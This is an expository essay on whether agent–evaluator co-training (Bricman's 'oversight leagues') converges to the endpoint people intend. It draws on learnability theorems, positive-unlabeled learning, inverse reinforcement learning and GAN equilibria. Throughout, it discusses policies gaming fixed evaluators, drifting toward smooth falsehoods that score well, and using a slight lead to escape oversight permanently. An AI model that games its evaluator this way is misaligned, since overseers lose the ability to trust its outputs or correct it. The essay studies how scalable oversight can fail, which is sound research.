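# Which Fixed Point Does Agent–Evaluator Co-Training Converge To?

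## The training scheme and the question of where it ends

In agent–evaluator co-training, developers train two machine-learning models against each other. One of them, the policy, produces behavior: answers to questions, summaries, moves in a game. The other, the evaluator, scores that behavior, and the policy learns from the scores. Developers update the two in turn or together, so what each model learns depends on the current state of the other. Some proposals use the scheme for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In these proposals, people provide only a fixed set of examples of good behavior, called seed examples, before co-training starts. Developers hope that competition with the policy will improve the evaluator until its scores reflect what those people wanted. Where the process ends matters a lot because many different endpoints may be consistent with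 the same examples.

### Policies, evaluators and reward models

A language model's policy is a probability distribution over outputs $y$ given a prompt $x$, which Lambert (2025) writes as $\pi(y \mid x)$ in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If a model answers a question about a mushroom with "do not eat it" nine times in ten and with "it is safe" otherwise, those two probabilities are its policy for that prompt. An evaluator is a function that takes the prompt and the output and returns a number. For example, a grader might give 0.9 to "do not eat it" and 0.1 to "it is safe". Models called judges, critics and discriminators in the literature are also evaluators.

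A reward model is an evaluator that stands in for human judgment during training. In the basic recipe that Lambert describes, developers start with a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences between outputs, fit a reward model to those preferences, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters mostly prefer replies that admit uncertainty, the reward model will tend to give hedged replies higher scores, even on prompts that no rater saw. Developers use a reward model because it extrapolates in this way, but the extrapolation can also go wrong.

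The trouble grows as the policy changes. An improving policy can produce outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data, which is the motive that *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) gives for several recent methods that keep updating the reward model alongside the policy. An alternative is to hold the policy back. Developers measure how far it has moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

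$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions agree and grows as $P$ puts weight where $Q$ put little. If the mushroom model began by giving each of its two answers half the time, its later nine-to-one policy has a divergence from its starting policy of $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2$, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The training objective in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward. This penalty is meant to keep the policy's outputs where the reward model can score them sensibly, and away from gibberish that happens to score highly. It is one kind of anchor, meaning anything outside the loop that keeps pulling the loop in one direction. Other anchors include seed examples that developers replay in every round, a judge that they leave frozen,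 and a program that checks answers.

### The game that the scheme comes from

The best-known case of two networks that improve by competition is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator to turn random noise into, for instance, images of handwritten digits, and a discriminator to estimate the probability that an image came from the training data and not from the generator. They likened the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In the vocabulary of co-training the generator is the policy, the discriminator is the evaluator, and the real images play the part of the seed examples. The two networks play a game over a single quantity:

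$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Here $D(x)$ is the discriminator's probability that $x$ is real, and $G(z)$ is the image the generator makes from noise $z$. The discriminator's updates increase the quantity by making $D$ high for real images and low for generated ones, while the generator's updates decrease it.

A game like this, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, is called a zero-sum game. In matching pennies, the textbook example, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins a penny from the other if the sides match and loses a penny if they differ. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing alone. Matching pennies has only one, in which both players choose heads or tails at random with equal odds. Other games have several. Two drivers who meet on a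 narrow road are equally safe if both keep left or both keep right, and each arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. Equilibrium selection is whatever decides between them, which for driving is mostly local history. For the GAN, Goodfellow and colleagues describe a point at which neither side can improve. At that point, the fakes have the same distribution as the real images, and the discriminator can do no better than give every image a probability of one half of being real.

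Describing an equilibrium does not show that training will reach it. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and gradient training changes them in small steps, each in the direction that most improves the objective locally. For example, with a single parameter $w$, a penalty of $(w-3)^2$ and a step size of 0.1, gradient training moves $w$ from 0 to 0.6, then to 1.08, and so on towards 3. The objective in that example is fixed, but Goodfellow and colleagues trained a GAN by alternating updates to the discriminator and the generator, so each network's update changes the other's objective.

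Language-model versions of the loop work much the same way. In *GLARE* (2026), a method for forecasting social dynamics, the discriminator trains on sets that hold one positive response and several samples from the current policy, and learns to rank the positive response highest. Its score then becomes the policy's reward. The paper cautions against reading that score as a measure of quality independent of the policy, and the caution applies to the whole family of methods. The labels in such training record where an output came from, so a policy output as good as any human example is still labeled negative.

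### Oversight leagues

Paul Bricman applied this loop to alignment in *Hypothesis Subspace*, a 2022 series of proposals he wrote at Refine, a program hosted by the AI safety company Conjecture. He called the approach "oversight leagues", alluding to AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, which trained against a league of its own variants.

Five assumptions motivate the proposal. First, people are unlikely to write down human values in closed form before transformative AI arrives, so the best available option is an imperfect evaluator. Second, a sufficiently capable policy can game any fixed evaluator by winning high scores without doing what the scores are meant to measure. Bricman ranks policies and evaluators on a single scale of capability. Third, human overseers cannot improve at an arbitrary rate, so a policy would eventually game them as well. Fourth, the policy still learns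 from the contest if the evaluator's lead stays within a small range. Fifth, even a slight lead for the policy is catastrophic, because the policy could use it to make its advantage permanent. Together, these assumptions call for an automated evaluator that improves at least as fast as the policy and never falls behind.

The scheme aligns the policy with the evaluator, which Bricman considers the manageable part because the evaluator runs on a computer. It then tries to align the evaluator with people, using the fixed seed of positive examples and a growing set of negative examples from the policy. The negative examples become subtler as the policy improves. Bricman describes the result as a zero-sum game that leaves no incentive for collusion.

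Since the evaluator must stay ahead, Bricman gives it more learning signals. It can train on old adversarial examples and try to predict which stage of training each one came from, which might teach it about its systematic blind spots. "Contrastive dreaming" generates additional training inputs by optimizing the input while keeping the weights fixed. "Future exploitation" simulates several rounds ahead and adjusts the evaluator's current update so that the policy cannot easily counter it. Tools for inspecting a network's internals are optional, but developers could reserve them for the evaluator to protect its lead.

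An early comment gave a counterexample to the assumption that capability falls on a single scale. Suppose a crude evaluator only rejects policies with one particular source code. Almost every policy can game it, except the one it rejects, and that one might be able to game a far stronger evaluator. Bricman agreed that the single scale was probably the most fragile of the assumptions. Without it, the two models could keep beating each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with no overall progress.

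### Shimi's objection

The most important objection here came from the alignment researcher Adam Shimi, and Bricman quoted it in the same comments. Shimi argued that the oversight process may have many "limits" that are coherent with the initial examples, and that Bricman had given no clear argument that the process would reach one that people actually want. The lack of such an argument does not show that the process would reach a bad one.

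Bricman granted much of it. Bricman's case for the scheme was that the policy can supply unlimited negative examples, but Bricman was unsure whether training against them would force the evaluator all the way to accurate human preferences. GANs seemed to be evidence both ways. Their outputs get much closer than random noise to distributions that nobody could write down, but they still contain artifacts. Bricman also wondered how GANs compare with generative models trained on positive examples alone, since the difference would show what adversarial training adds.

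Neither GAN observation obviously addresses Shimi's point. Both concern how closely a generator's output resembles a large sample that researchers already have. Thousands of photographs largely determine what a face looks like. An evaluator of human intentions, unlike a face generator, has to be right about matters that its data leave open.

Suppose the seed consists of fifty news article summaries, all accurate and smoothly written. One evaluator scores accuracy. Another scores whether a reader who has not seen the article would find the summary believable. Both give high marks to the seed examples and low marks to the garbled text that an untrained policy produces. They differ on summaries that are smooth but false. At this stage such summaries are off-support, meaning that they appear neither among the seed examples nor in the policy's current output. Several endpoints therefore fit the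 seed equally well, which is called underdetermination.

Set out as premises, the objection runs as follows:

1. Several endpoints fit the seed examples.
2. Training has no access to what separates those endpoints.
3. Therefore something other than the seed decides which of them training reaches.

Identification theorems address the premise that several endpoints fit the human data, since they establish what a given kind of data can determine no matter how much of it is available. Researchers can also investigate the premise experimentally by training several evaluators on the same human data and looking for inputs on which the evaluators disagree.

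The dispute is over what information the evaluator can access. In the news example, a policy that trains against the believability evaluator will drift towards believable falsehoods. Those falsehoods will enter the evaluator's training as negatives, and the evaluator may then learn to tell them from accurate summaries. Bricman is counting on this mechanism, and it could work, but only if the policy produces informative outputs and the evaluator can detect what is wrong with them, which may be impossible if it never sees the articles. Theorems about the game's equilibria can show what the evaluator could learn this way in principle, but finding out what it learns in practice takes experiments in which it keeps training on the policy's outputs while researchers compare its scores with an independent standard. An anchor that carries fresh information, such as a program that checks each summary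 against its article, would make the premise false.

If both premises hold, the candidates for "something other than the seed" include the starting parameters, the size and order of the updates, the architecture of the models, and any built-in preference for some kinds of solution. Evidence on these comes from the theory of learning dynamics and from games small enough that researchers can list every equilibrium and count how often training reaches each one. Bricman (2022), in *Cataloguing Priors in Theory and Practice*, surveyed such preferences, including those for simple, fast or stable solutions, and conceded that simplicity cannot pick out human objectives from all those that would explain human behavior, since people do not appear to value the simplest thing that would explain it.

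### Settling, uniqueness and the wanted endpoint

The word "limit" in Shimi's objection covers several concepts that are distinct in dynamical systems theory. A fixed point is a state that a process leaves unchanged. In co-training, it is a policy–evaluator pair that further training does not alter. For example, repeatedly taking the cube root of 8 gives 2, 1.26, 1.08 and so on towards 1. Any other positive starting number, such as 0.001, also leads to 1, and any negative one leads to −1. Both 1 and −1 are fixed points, and the set of starting points that lead to each is called its basin of attraction. Zero is also a fixed point, but a sequence that starts at any other number, however close to zero, moves away from it and never returns. Similarly, a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, can be a fixed point that training almost never reaches.

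Some processes never settle at a fixed point and instead approach a limit cycle, a closed loop that neighboring paths spiral into. A pendulum clock does this, returning to the same arc after a small push. In co-training, a policy might use flattery until the evaluator learns to penalize it, switch to false precision until the evaluator catches that, and return to flattery once the evaluator's training has shifted to other faults. One symptom would be evaluator drift, a change in the evaluator's scores relative to the intended standard as developers retrain it. For example, an answer might score 0.3 one month and 0.7 the next while people's opinion of it stayed the same.

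For any such scheme, we can ask whether training settles, whether the endpoint is unique, and whether it is the one people wanted. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. For example, the cube-root process settles from every start, but where it settles depends on the start. The rule "halve the number and add one" always ends at 2, even if the intended endpoint was 3.

To test uniqueness, Bricman later proposed resampling the seed examples with replacement, running a league from each resampled set, and measuring how far apart the resulting evaluators are. Bricman argued that agreement should raise confidence a little, though a procedure that reliably reaches the same place need not reach a good one. On this view, human values look fairly stable across times and places, while distorted versions of them would conflict with one another and so be unlikely to share one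 large basin. That seems too hopeful, because distortions can have a common cause. If all fifty summaries in the seed are smooth as well as accurate, those in every resampled set will be too, and the leagues could produce closely matching evaluators that reward smoothness.

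## Theorems: what a fixed set of examples can determine

More examples of accurate, smoothly written summaries in the seed would not distinguish the accuracy evaluator from the believability evaluator, because those summaries would also be believable. Learning theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s. Their results mostly support Shimi's premise that several endpoints fit the seed, though some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless.

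### Gold's theorem

In 1967 Mark Gold asked when a learner can work out a language from example sentences alone. A language here is any set of strings, so the set of all acceptable summaries counts as one. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) restates the problem as a game. An adversary picks a language from a known, possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, as long as each one eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses a candidate. The learner succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on. It never sees a string from outside the language, and it gets no feedback on its guesses.

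Gold proved that for some lists of candidates no learner can succeed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof uses integers in place of sentences. Suppose the candidates include the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of everything from that integer up. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on. The learner must eventually guess "everything from 0 up", because otherwise the adversary could keep counting forever and the learner would fail on that set. As soon as the learner makes this guess, the adversary reveals −1 and continues counting up until the learner guesses "everything from −1 up". The adversary then reveals −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the right answer is "all integers", but the learner makes infinitely many wrong guesses.

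The trap works because any finite sample of the integers also fits a smaller candidate. In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a list of languages avoids the trap exactly when each language has a finite "tell-tale" subset that is not contained in any candidate that is a proper subset of that language.

A learner can still fail when examples are drawn at random, which may be a better model of people writing summaries than an adversary who times each example to mislead. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, strengthened an older result of Angluin's to show this. If no learner can succeed on every language in a list in Gold's game, then for any learner there is a language on the list, and a way of drawing examples from it at random, that gives at least a one-in-three chance of infinitely many wrong guesses.

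Gold's learner also has an endless stream of examples, far more than a seed provides. When the number of examples is fixed in advance, a learner may be unable to tell even two candidate languages apart. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example, one language contains all strings and the other contains only those of even length. A learner with an endless stream can guess "even length" until an odd-length string appears. But after any fixed number of even-length strings, both candidates remain possible.

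If every accurate summary is also believable, a seed of accurate summaries fits both an evaluator that checks accuracy and one that checks believability. People who write a seed can rule out the believability evaluator by including accurate summaries of surprising events, which it would mark down. But an evaluator that accepts anything either accurate or believable would still fit, as would one that accepts everything, because positive examples can only rule out evaluators that are too strict.

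### Producing good outputs without knowing the standard

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's main result is much more encouraging, but it is for a different task, in which the learner responds to each example by producing a new string from the language instead of naming the language. They proved that one algorithm works for every countable list of infinite languages, meaning that from some point on all its outputs are new and valid. If the candidates are arithmetic progressions and the learner has seen 4 and 10, it can safely output 16, 22 and 28 without knowing which progression the adversary chose.

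For harder lists, the algorithm goes through the candidates in a fixed order and drops those that the examples contradict. It marks a remaining candidate as "critical" if it is a subset of every remaining candidate before it, so the critical candidates form a nested chain. The true language eventually becomes critical and stays so, because any earlier candidate that does not contain it lacks one of its strings and is dropped once the adversary reveals that string. From then on, every later critical candidate is a subset of the true language. The algorithm therefore generates from the last critical candidate it has reached, which is eventually safe, although it never determines which candidate is true or when its output became safe. If the list is finite, a fixed number of examples is enough, so the finite case is the closest to a seed.

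The two tasks resemble those of the policy and the evaluator in co-training. A policy only has to produce good outputs, while an evaluator has to judge whatever the policy produces, which is closer to identifying the language. A seed that leaves the evaluator underdetermined could therefore still support a well-behaved policy, provided the policy kept to outputs that every evaluator consistent with the seed would accept. Ordinary co-training doesn't encourage this, because it rewards the policy for outputs that its own evaluator rates highly, even if the others would reject them. The theorem also assumes that the right standard is on the list and that the algorithm can check any string against any candidate. These are strong assumptions when the standard is what people intended.

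### The cost in breadth

The algorithm stays valid by restricting its output to ever thinner parts of the language, much as a GAN may end up generating only a few kinds of image, a failure known as mode collapse. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for any list on which Gold's learner fails, no generator can always end up both valid and able to produce everything in the language. Their proof covers every model that writes text one token at a time. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) proves that validity with exact coverage is possible precisely when Angluin's condition holds.

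Covering part of a language is easier than covering all of it. Suppose the strings of the language are ranked, for instance by importance. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, recall their earlier proof that a valid generator can always cover half of the ranking in the long run. No generator can guarantee more, because an adversary who reveals one string per turn can reveal the other half before the generator produces it. If the adversary only ever reveals part of the language, the guarantee shrinks to half of that part's share, according to *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025). A generator that saw examples from only a tenth of the acceptable outputs could therefore be sure of covering only a twentieth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) reports lists for which accepting some invalid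 outputs does not increase coverage.

A generator can also have good average coverage and still leave large gaps. If we delete from the positive integers the runs from $2^k$ to $2^k+k$ for every $k$, almost everything remains by the ranking measure, yet the gaps grow without limit. Kleinberg and Wei showed that for some lists, every valid generator must leave such "sparse holes". In a space where nearby points stand for similar texts, a hole could be a whole topic or style that the generator almost never produces. A later paper, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026), shows that in two or more dimensions there may be no single best generator, because the best possible coverage of one candidate language can require worse coverage of another. This is a harder problem for co-training, because somebody then has to decide which candidates matter more, and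 the examples don't determine the answer.

Kalavasis and colleagues showed that if a learner also sees correctly labeled strings from outside the language, it can achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable list of candidate languages. The learner can try the candidates in order and drop each one when an example contradicts it. With positive examples alone, it may get stuck on a candidate that is too large, which a labeled negative would eventually rule out. The result is promising for oversight leagues, but the theorem requires negatives that really are outside the language.

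### Labels that record the source

Labels that record only who wrote an output, as in *GLARE*, do not show whether it is bad. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such labels teach an evaluator to recognize style instead of sound reasoning. In their method, a solution from the policy counts as positive if its final answer matches the expert's. They also put corrupted copies of expert solutions among the negatives, so that both classes contain both styles. They concede that a solution with a matching answer can still contain an error. Their method also needs a final answer to compare, which summaries and advice rarely have.

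It is more accurate to treat the policy's outputs as unlabeled, a mixture of good and bad in unknown proportions. Statisticians call the resulting problem learning from positive and unlabeled data. If $P_p$ is the distribution of good outputs, $P_n$ that of bad ones and $\alpha$ the share of good outputs in what the policy produces, then the policy's distribution is

$$P_u=\alpha P_p+(1-\alpha)P_n$$

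The seed gives an estimate of $P_p$ and the policy's outputs give $P_u$, but nothing gives $\alpha$ or $P_n$ separately. Suppose an evaluator that cannot see the news articles sorts summaries into plain, detailed and garbled ones:

| | Plain | Detailed | Garbled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed examples | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Policy outputs | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Bad outputs, if 80% of policy outputs are good | 0 | 0 | 1 |
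| Bad outputs, if 50% of policy outputs are good | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Both accounts fit perfectly. For plain summaries, $0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0$ and $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.3$ both equal 0.4, and the other columns work out in the same way. If 80% are good, every plain summary from the policy is accurate. If 50% are good, only 62.5% of the plain ones are, and the rest are smooth falsehoods. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) gives the general recipe. For any $c$ between 0 and 1, we can replace $\alpha$ with $c\alpha$ and $P_n$ with

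$$P_n'=\frac{(1-c)\,\alpha P_p+(1-\alpha)P_n}{1-c\alpha}$$

and the mixture stays the same. Here $c=0.625$ leads from the 80% account to the 50% one, and other values give every share in between and below. More samples would only measure the same mixture more precisely.

Researchers get a unique answer by adding an assumption. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, lists several. The weakest is irreducibility, which requires that the distribution of bad outputs not be a mixture containing the distribution of good ones. As *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) explains, this amounts to choosing the split that makes the two classes as different as possible. In the example, that is the 80% split, so assuming irreducibility rules out the smooth falsehoods that an overseer would worry about. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation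 for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) notes that irreducibility fails whenever every item could be either good or bad. Even when it holds, estimates can converge arbitrarily slowly, according to *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021).

The equation also assumes that the policy's good outputs are distributed like the seed. If the third column held bullet-point summaries, a form no seed writer used, both accounts would classify them all as bad. Showing the evaluator the articles would not fix this, but it would address the smooth falsehoods. Accurate and inaccurate plain summaries would then be different kinds of input, and only the accurate kind appears in the seed, so irreducibility would be a reasonable assumption. For detecting these falsehoods, what the evaluator can see matters more than how many examples it has.

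### What behavior reveals about rewards

Developers can also learn an evaluator through inverse reinforcement learning, which looks at how people act over time and infers which rewards would make their behavior sensible. In an early paper on the method, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) point out that for any observed policy, many reward functions would make it optimal. One is a reward of zero for everything, which makes all actions equally good. They proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin, but this rule is a heuristic that doesn't come from the data.

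Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much remains open for a person who usually takes the better action but sometimes takes others. Let $\pi(a\mid s)$ be the probability that this person takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $T(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability that situation $s'$ follows, $\lambda$ the degree of randomness in the choices, and $\gamma$ a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Then every reward function of the form

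$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces the same behavior, where $v$ can be any function of the situation. With 10 situations and 4 actions in each, there are 40 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation sum to one, and 10 remain free. The freedom comes from the future. Someone who takes a dull job may like the work or may want the promotion that comes later, and the choice looks the same either way.

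When there is only one answer and nothing follows it, $v$ only adds the same constant to every option, so the ambiguity about the future disappears. This is the setting closest to a chatbot's. If people would say "do not eat it" nine times in ten and "it is safe" otherwise, the first answer's reward exceeds the second's by $\lambda\log 9$, or about $2.2\lambda$. But the calculation requires the probability of every possible answer, and a seed typically holds only one answer to each question.

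Comparisons can reveal more about a reward function than demonstrations. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, cataloged what remains unknown about the reward even with unlimited data of each kind. Raters who make mistakes can be more informative than perfect ones. In a standard model of noisy choice, a rater picks the better of two behaviors 73% of the time if their total rewards differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3, so the error rate determines the size of the difference, while a perfect rater's choices show only which behavior is better. If raters can compare all possible fragments of behavior, noisy choices determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment, provided the noise has exactly the assumed form.

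### When the ambiguity is harmless

We need a reward function only for what we do with it, so Skalse and colleagues call a data source sufficient for a purpose if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose. Most sources are sufficient for finding the best policy in the environment where the data came from, but error-free comparisons are not when outcomes are uncertain. For example, if we know only that someone prefers a correct answer to no answer, and no answer to a wrong one, we cannot tell whether they would prefer a guess that is right half the time to no answer.

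Varied data removes more of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved that the behavior of two demonstrators with the same reward function is usually enough to determine that function up to a constant, if they have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition on the two environments. In the example of the dull job, it would help to watch someone with the same tastes but no prospect of promotion.

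Problems arise again if developers use the learned reward in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 average to 1, and so do rewards of −98 and 100, so developers can't tell from a policy which pair is right. If outcome A becomes 90% likely, the first pair still averages 1, but the second averages −78.2. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the outcome probabilities change, a reward function that fitted the old behavior perfectly can have any average value.

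### Values and mistakes

These results assume that researchers know how a person's rewards turn into actions, but people make mistakes, some of them systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) therefore describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", the procedure that turns rewards into behavior. Someone who loses at chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. If the planner can be anything, every reward function fits every behavior. Observing the person in more environments may not help, because a suitable planner can also account for the new behavior.

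Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. Bricman concedes that simplicity cannot pick out human objectives, and Armstrong and Mindermann give a formal version of that claim. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest by this measure. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that just lists what the person does. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and uses a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. We can build either one from any explanation that fits, by running its planner on its rewards to recover the behavior and then adding a few lines of code. Both are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. Similarly, a few lines can reverse the sign of the rewards and make the planner seek the lowest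 instead of the highest, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

The argument has weaknesses. What counts as "a few lines" depends on the programming language, and it is only a conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much longer than the absurd ones. People also read each other's intentions fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions, beyond simplicity, about what others are likely to want and where they tend to make mistakes. A language model has probably picked up many of these assumptions from human writing, so the practical outlook is better than the theorem alone suggests. But the model would then be relying on those assumptions to settle what the seed cannot. If three of the fifty summaries understate a company's losses, the seed alone does not determine whether the writers made mistakes or preferred flattering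 figures.

### When the remainder matters

One useful test for co-training is whether the evaluators that fit the seed agree on the best output. Suppose that for some article both the accuracy evaluator and the believability evaluator give the accurate summary 0.9, while a smooth but false summary gets 0.2 for accuracy and 0.85 for believability. Both evaluators rank the accurate summary first, so a policy that finds the best output will produce the accurate summary under either. If the false summary gets 0.95 for believability instead, that policy will produce the false summary under the believability evaluator. Policy training searches for high scores, so it tends to find such cases even when they are rare. Researchers have measured how often evaluators trained on the same human data disagree in this way.

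Agreement on the best output may not be enough in practice. Skalse and colleagues note that training often stops short of the optimum, so the ranking of inferior policies matters too. A policy that never finds the accurate summary would end up producing the falsehood, which scores 0.85. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model also spreads the policy's probability over many high-scoring outputs. If the starting model assigned the truth and the falsehood equal probability, a policy trained on scores of 0.9 and 0.85 would still produce the falsehood nearly as often as the truth.

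## Theorems: the equilibria of the game between policy and evaluator

Bricman hoped that an evaluator would learn from its policy's falsehoods to score them lower. What it learns depends on which equilibrium the two reach. At the equilibrium of the idealized GAN, the evaluator gives the same score to everything in the seed, and its scores for other outputs are largely arbitrary.

### The GAN optimum, step by step

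Let $p(x)$ be the share of output $x$ among the seed examples and $g(x)$ its share among the policy's outputs. With a finite list of possible outputs, the value that the evaluator $D$ tries to raise and the policy tries to lower is

$$V(g,D)=\sum_x \big[\,p(x)\log D(x)+g(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\big]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues first hold the policy fixed. The evaluator can then set each score separately, and since $a\log y+b\log(1-y)$ is largest at $y=a/(a+b)$, the best scores are

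$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+g(x)}$$

Putting these scores back into $V$ leaves a function of the policy alone. If $m=(p+g)/2$ is the average of the two distributions, each fraction is half of $p/m$ or $g/m$, and the halves add up to $-\log 4$:

$$V(g,D^*)=-\log 4+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,m)$$

The last two terms are twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance that is zero exactly when $p=g$ and never exceeds $\log 2$. The policy therefore has a single optimum, $g=p$. At this optimum, the value is $-\log 4$, or about −1.386, and the evaluator gives every seed output a score of 1/2.

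Suppose A is a plain accurate summary, B a detailed accurate one, and C a smooth falsehood:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed share | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Policy share during training | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Best evaluator's score against that policy | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Policy share at equilibrium | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Evaluator's score at equilibrium | 1/2 | 1/2 | anything from 0 to 1/2 |

During training, the value is −0.955 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.216. The policy can lower the value by dropping C, but A and B have the same score, so producing only A would do just as well as any mix of the two. If the policy produced only A, the best evaluator would lower A's score to 0.6/1.6, or 0.375, and raise B's to 1. The policy would then gain by moving towards B. It has nothing to gain from shifting between A and B only when their shares are 0.6 and 0.4.

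### What the equilibrium leaves open

At equilibrium C is never produced, so its score has no effect on $V$. The score only has to be low enough that the policy can't lower $V$ by producing C. If C scored 0.7, the policy could move a tenth of its output to C and lower $V$ by about 0.05, so the pair would not be an equilibrium. With any score up to 1/2, moving output to C does not lower $V$. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the solution as unique, with $D$ equal to 1/2 everywhere, but they note in their proof that $D$ need not be defined outside the two distributions. *A Mathematical Introduction to Generative Adversarial Nets (GAN)* (2020) states the result more carefully, with $D=1/2$ only where the data lie.

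The same policy can therefore be in equilibrium with many evaluators, including one that scores the falsehood C at 0 and one that scores it as high as the truth. The evaluator may have learned to give C a low score, but once the policy stops producing C, nothing in the objective keeps that score low. Training on old outputs, which Bricman proposed, would help. If half of the evaluator's negatives came from the earlier policy in the table and half from the equilibrium policy, the best scores would be 0.57 for A and B and 0 for C. Falsehoods that no policy ever produced would still have arbitrary scores.

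The evaluator also stops ranking the outputs it has seen. A and B both score 1/2, although the seed contains more of A. If a tenth of the seed summaries were inaccurate, the policy would reproduce them at the same rate and the evaluator would also score them 1/2. This is a poor result for an oversight league, which is supposed to produce an evaluator that stays ahead of the policy. In a GAN, an evaluator that does no better than chance is a sign of success, and developers usually keep the generator and discard the discriminator.

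### A finite seed

In practice $p$ is the seed itself, so with fifty summaries it assigns probability 1/50 to each and zero to every other text. An evaluator with unlimited capacity would score a fifty-first summary at 0, even if the policy wrote it in exactly the style of the seed writers. At the exact equilibrium, the policy therefore produces only the fifty seed summaries.

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) shows that the divergence minimized in the ideal game is a poor measure of generalization. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between a normal distribution and any finite sample from it is $\log 2$, the largest possible value. A generator that had learned the true distribution would therefore be as far from the training sample as one that produced noise, while a generator that memorized the sample would have a divergence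 of zero.

If the models were unlimited, Shimi's objection would not apply to the policy, because only one policy is optimal. But that policy would be useless on any new article. Useful generalization has to come from the limits and built-in biases of the actual models, and different limits can lead to different endpoints.

### Evaluators with limited capacity

Arora and colleagues replace the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the largest difference that any discriminator of a given size can detect. If the discriminator has $n$ parameters, roughly $n/\varepsilon^2$ training samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, are enough to measure this difference to within $\varepsilon$. This is enough because the number of meaningfully different discriminators of that size is limited, and each one's average score on a sample this large is close to its average on the full distribution.

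The same theorem implies that a generator that only repeats a fixed list of roughly $n/\varepsilon^2$ real items will also pass, because no discriminator of that size can distinguish the list from the full distribution by more than $\varepsilon$. Giving the discriminator more training data does not help, because its capacity is the limit. A passing score is therefore weak evidence that the generator covers everything in the data.

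For a language model with a million parameters and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the list has about 100 million items, so the theorem does not predict that a policy will visibly repeat itself. But the guarantee that the evaluator generalizes also requires a sample of that size, far more than a seed of fifty summaries. An evaluator built on a pretrained language model may still generalize well from fifty examples, but that would be because of its pretraining, which the theorem does not cover.

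### Policies that cannot match the seed

The derivation also assumes that the policy can reproduce the seed distribution. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, proved that otherwise there may be no equilibrium. In a one-dimensional version of their example, the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, but the generator can only produce normal distributions with a standard deviation of at most 1. Its best choice is a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best discriminator then gives a score of 1/3 at the center, where the generator produces too much, and about 0.94 at a distance of 3 on either side. If those scores stay fixed, the generator gains by shifting its mean to the left or right, but the best discriminator then changes too, so no pair of choices is stable.

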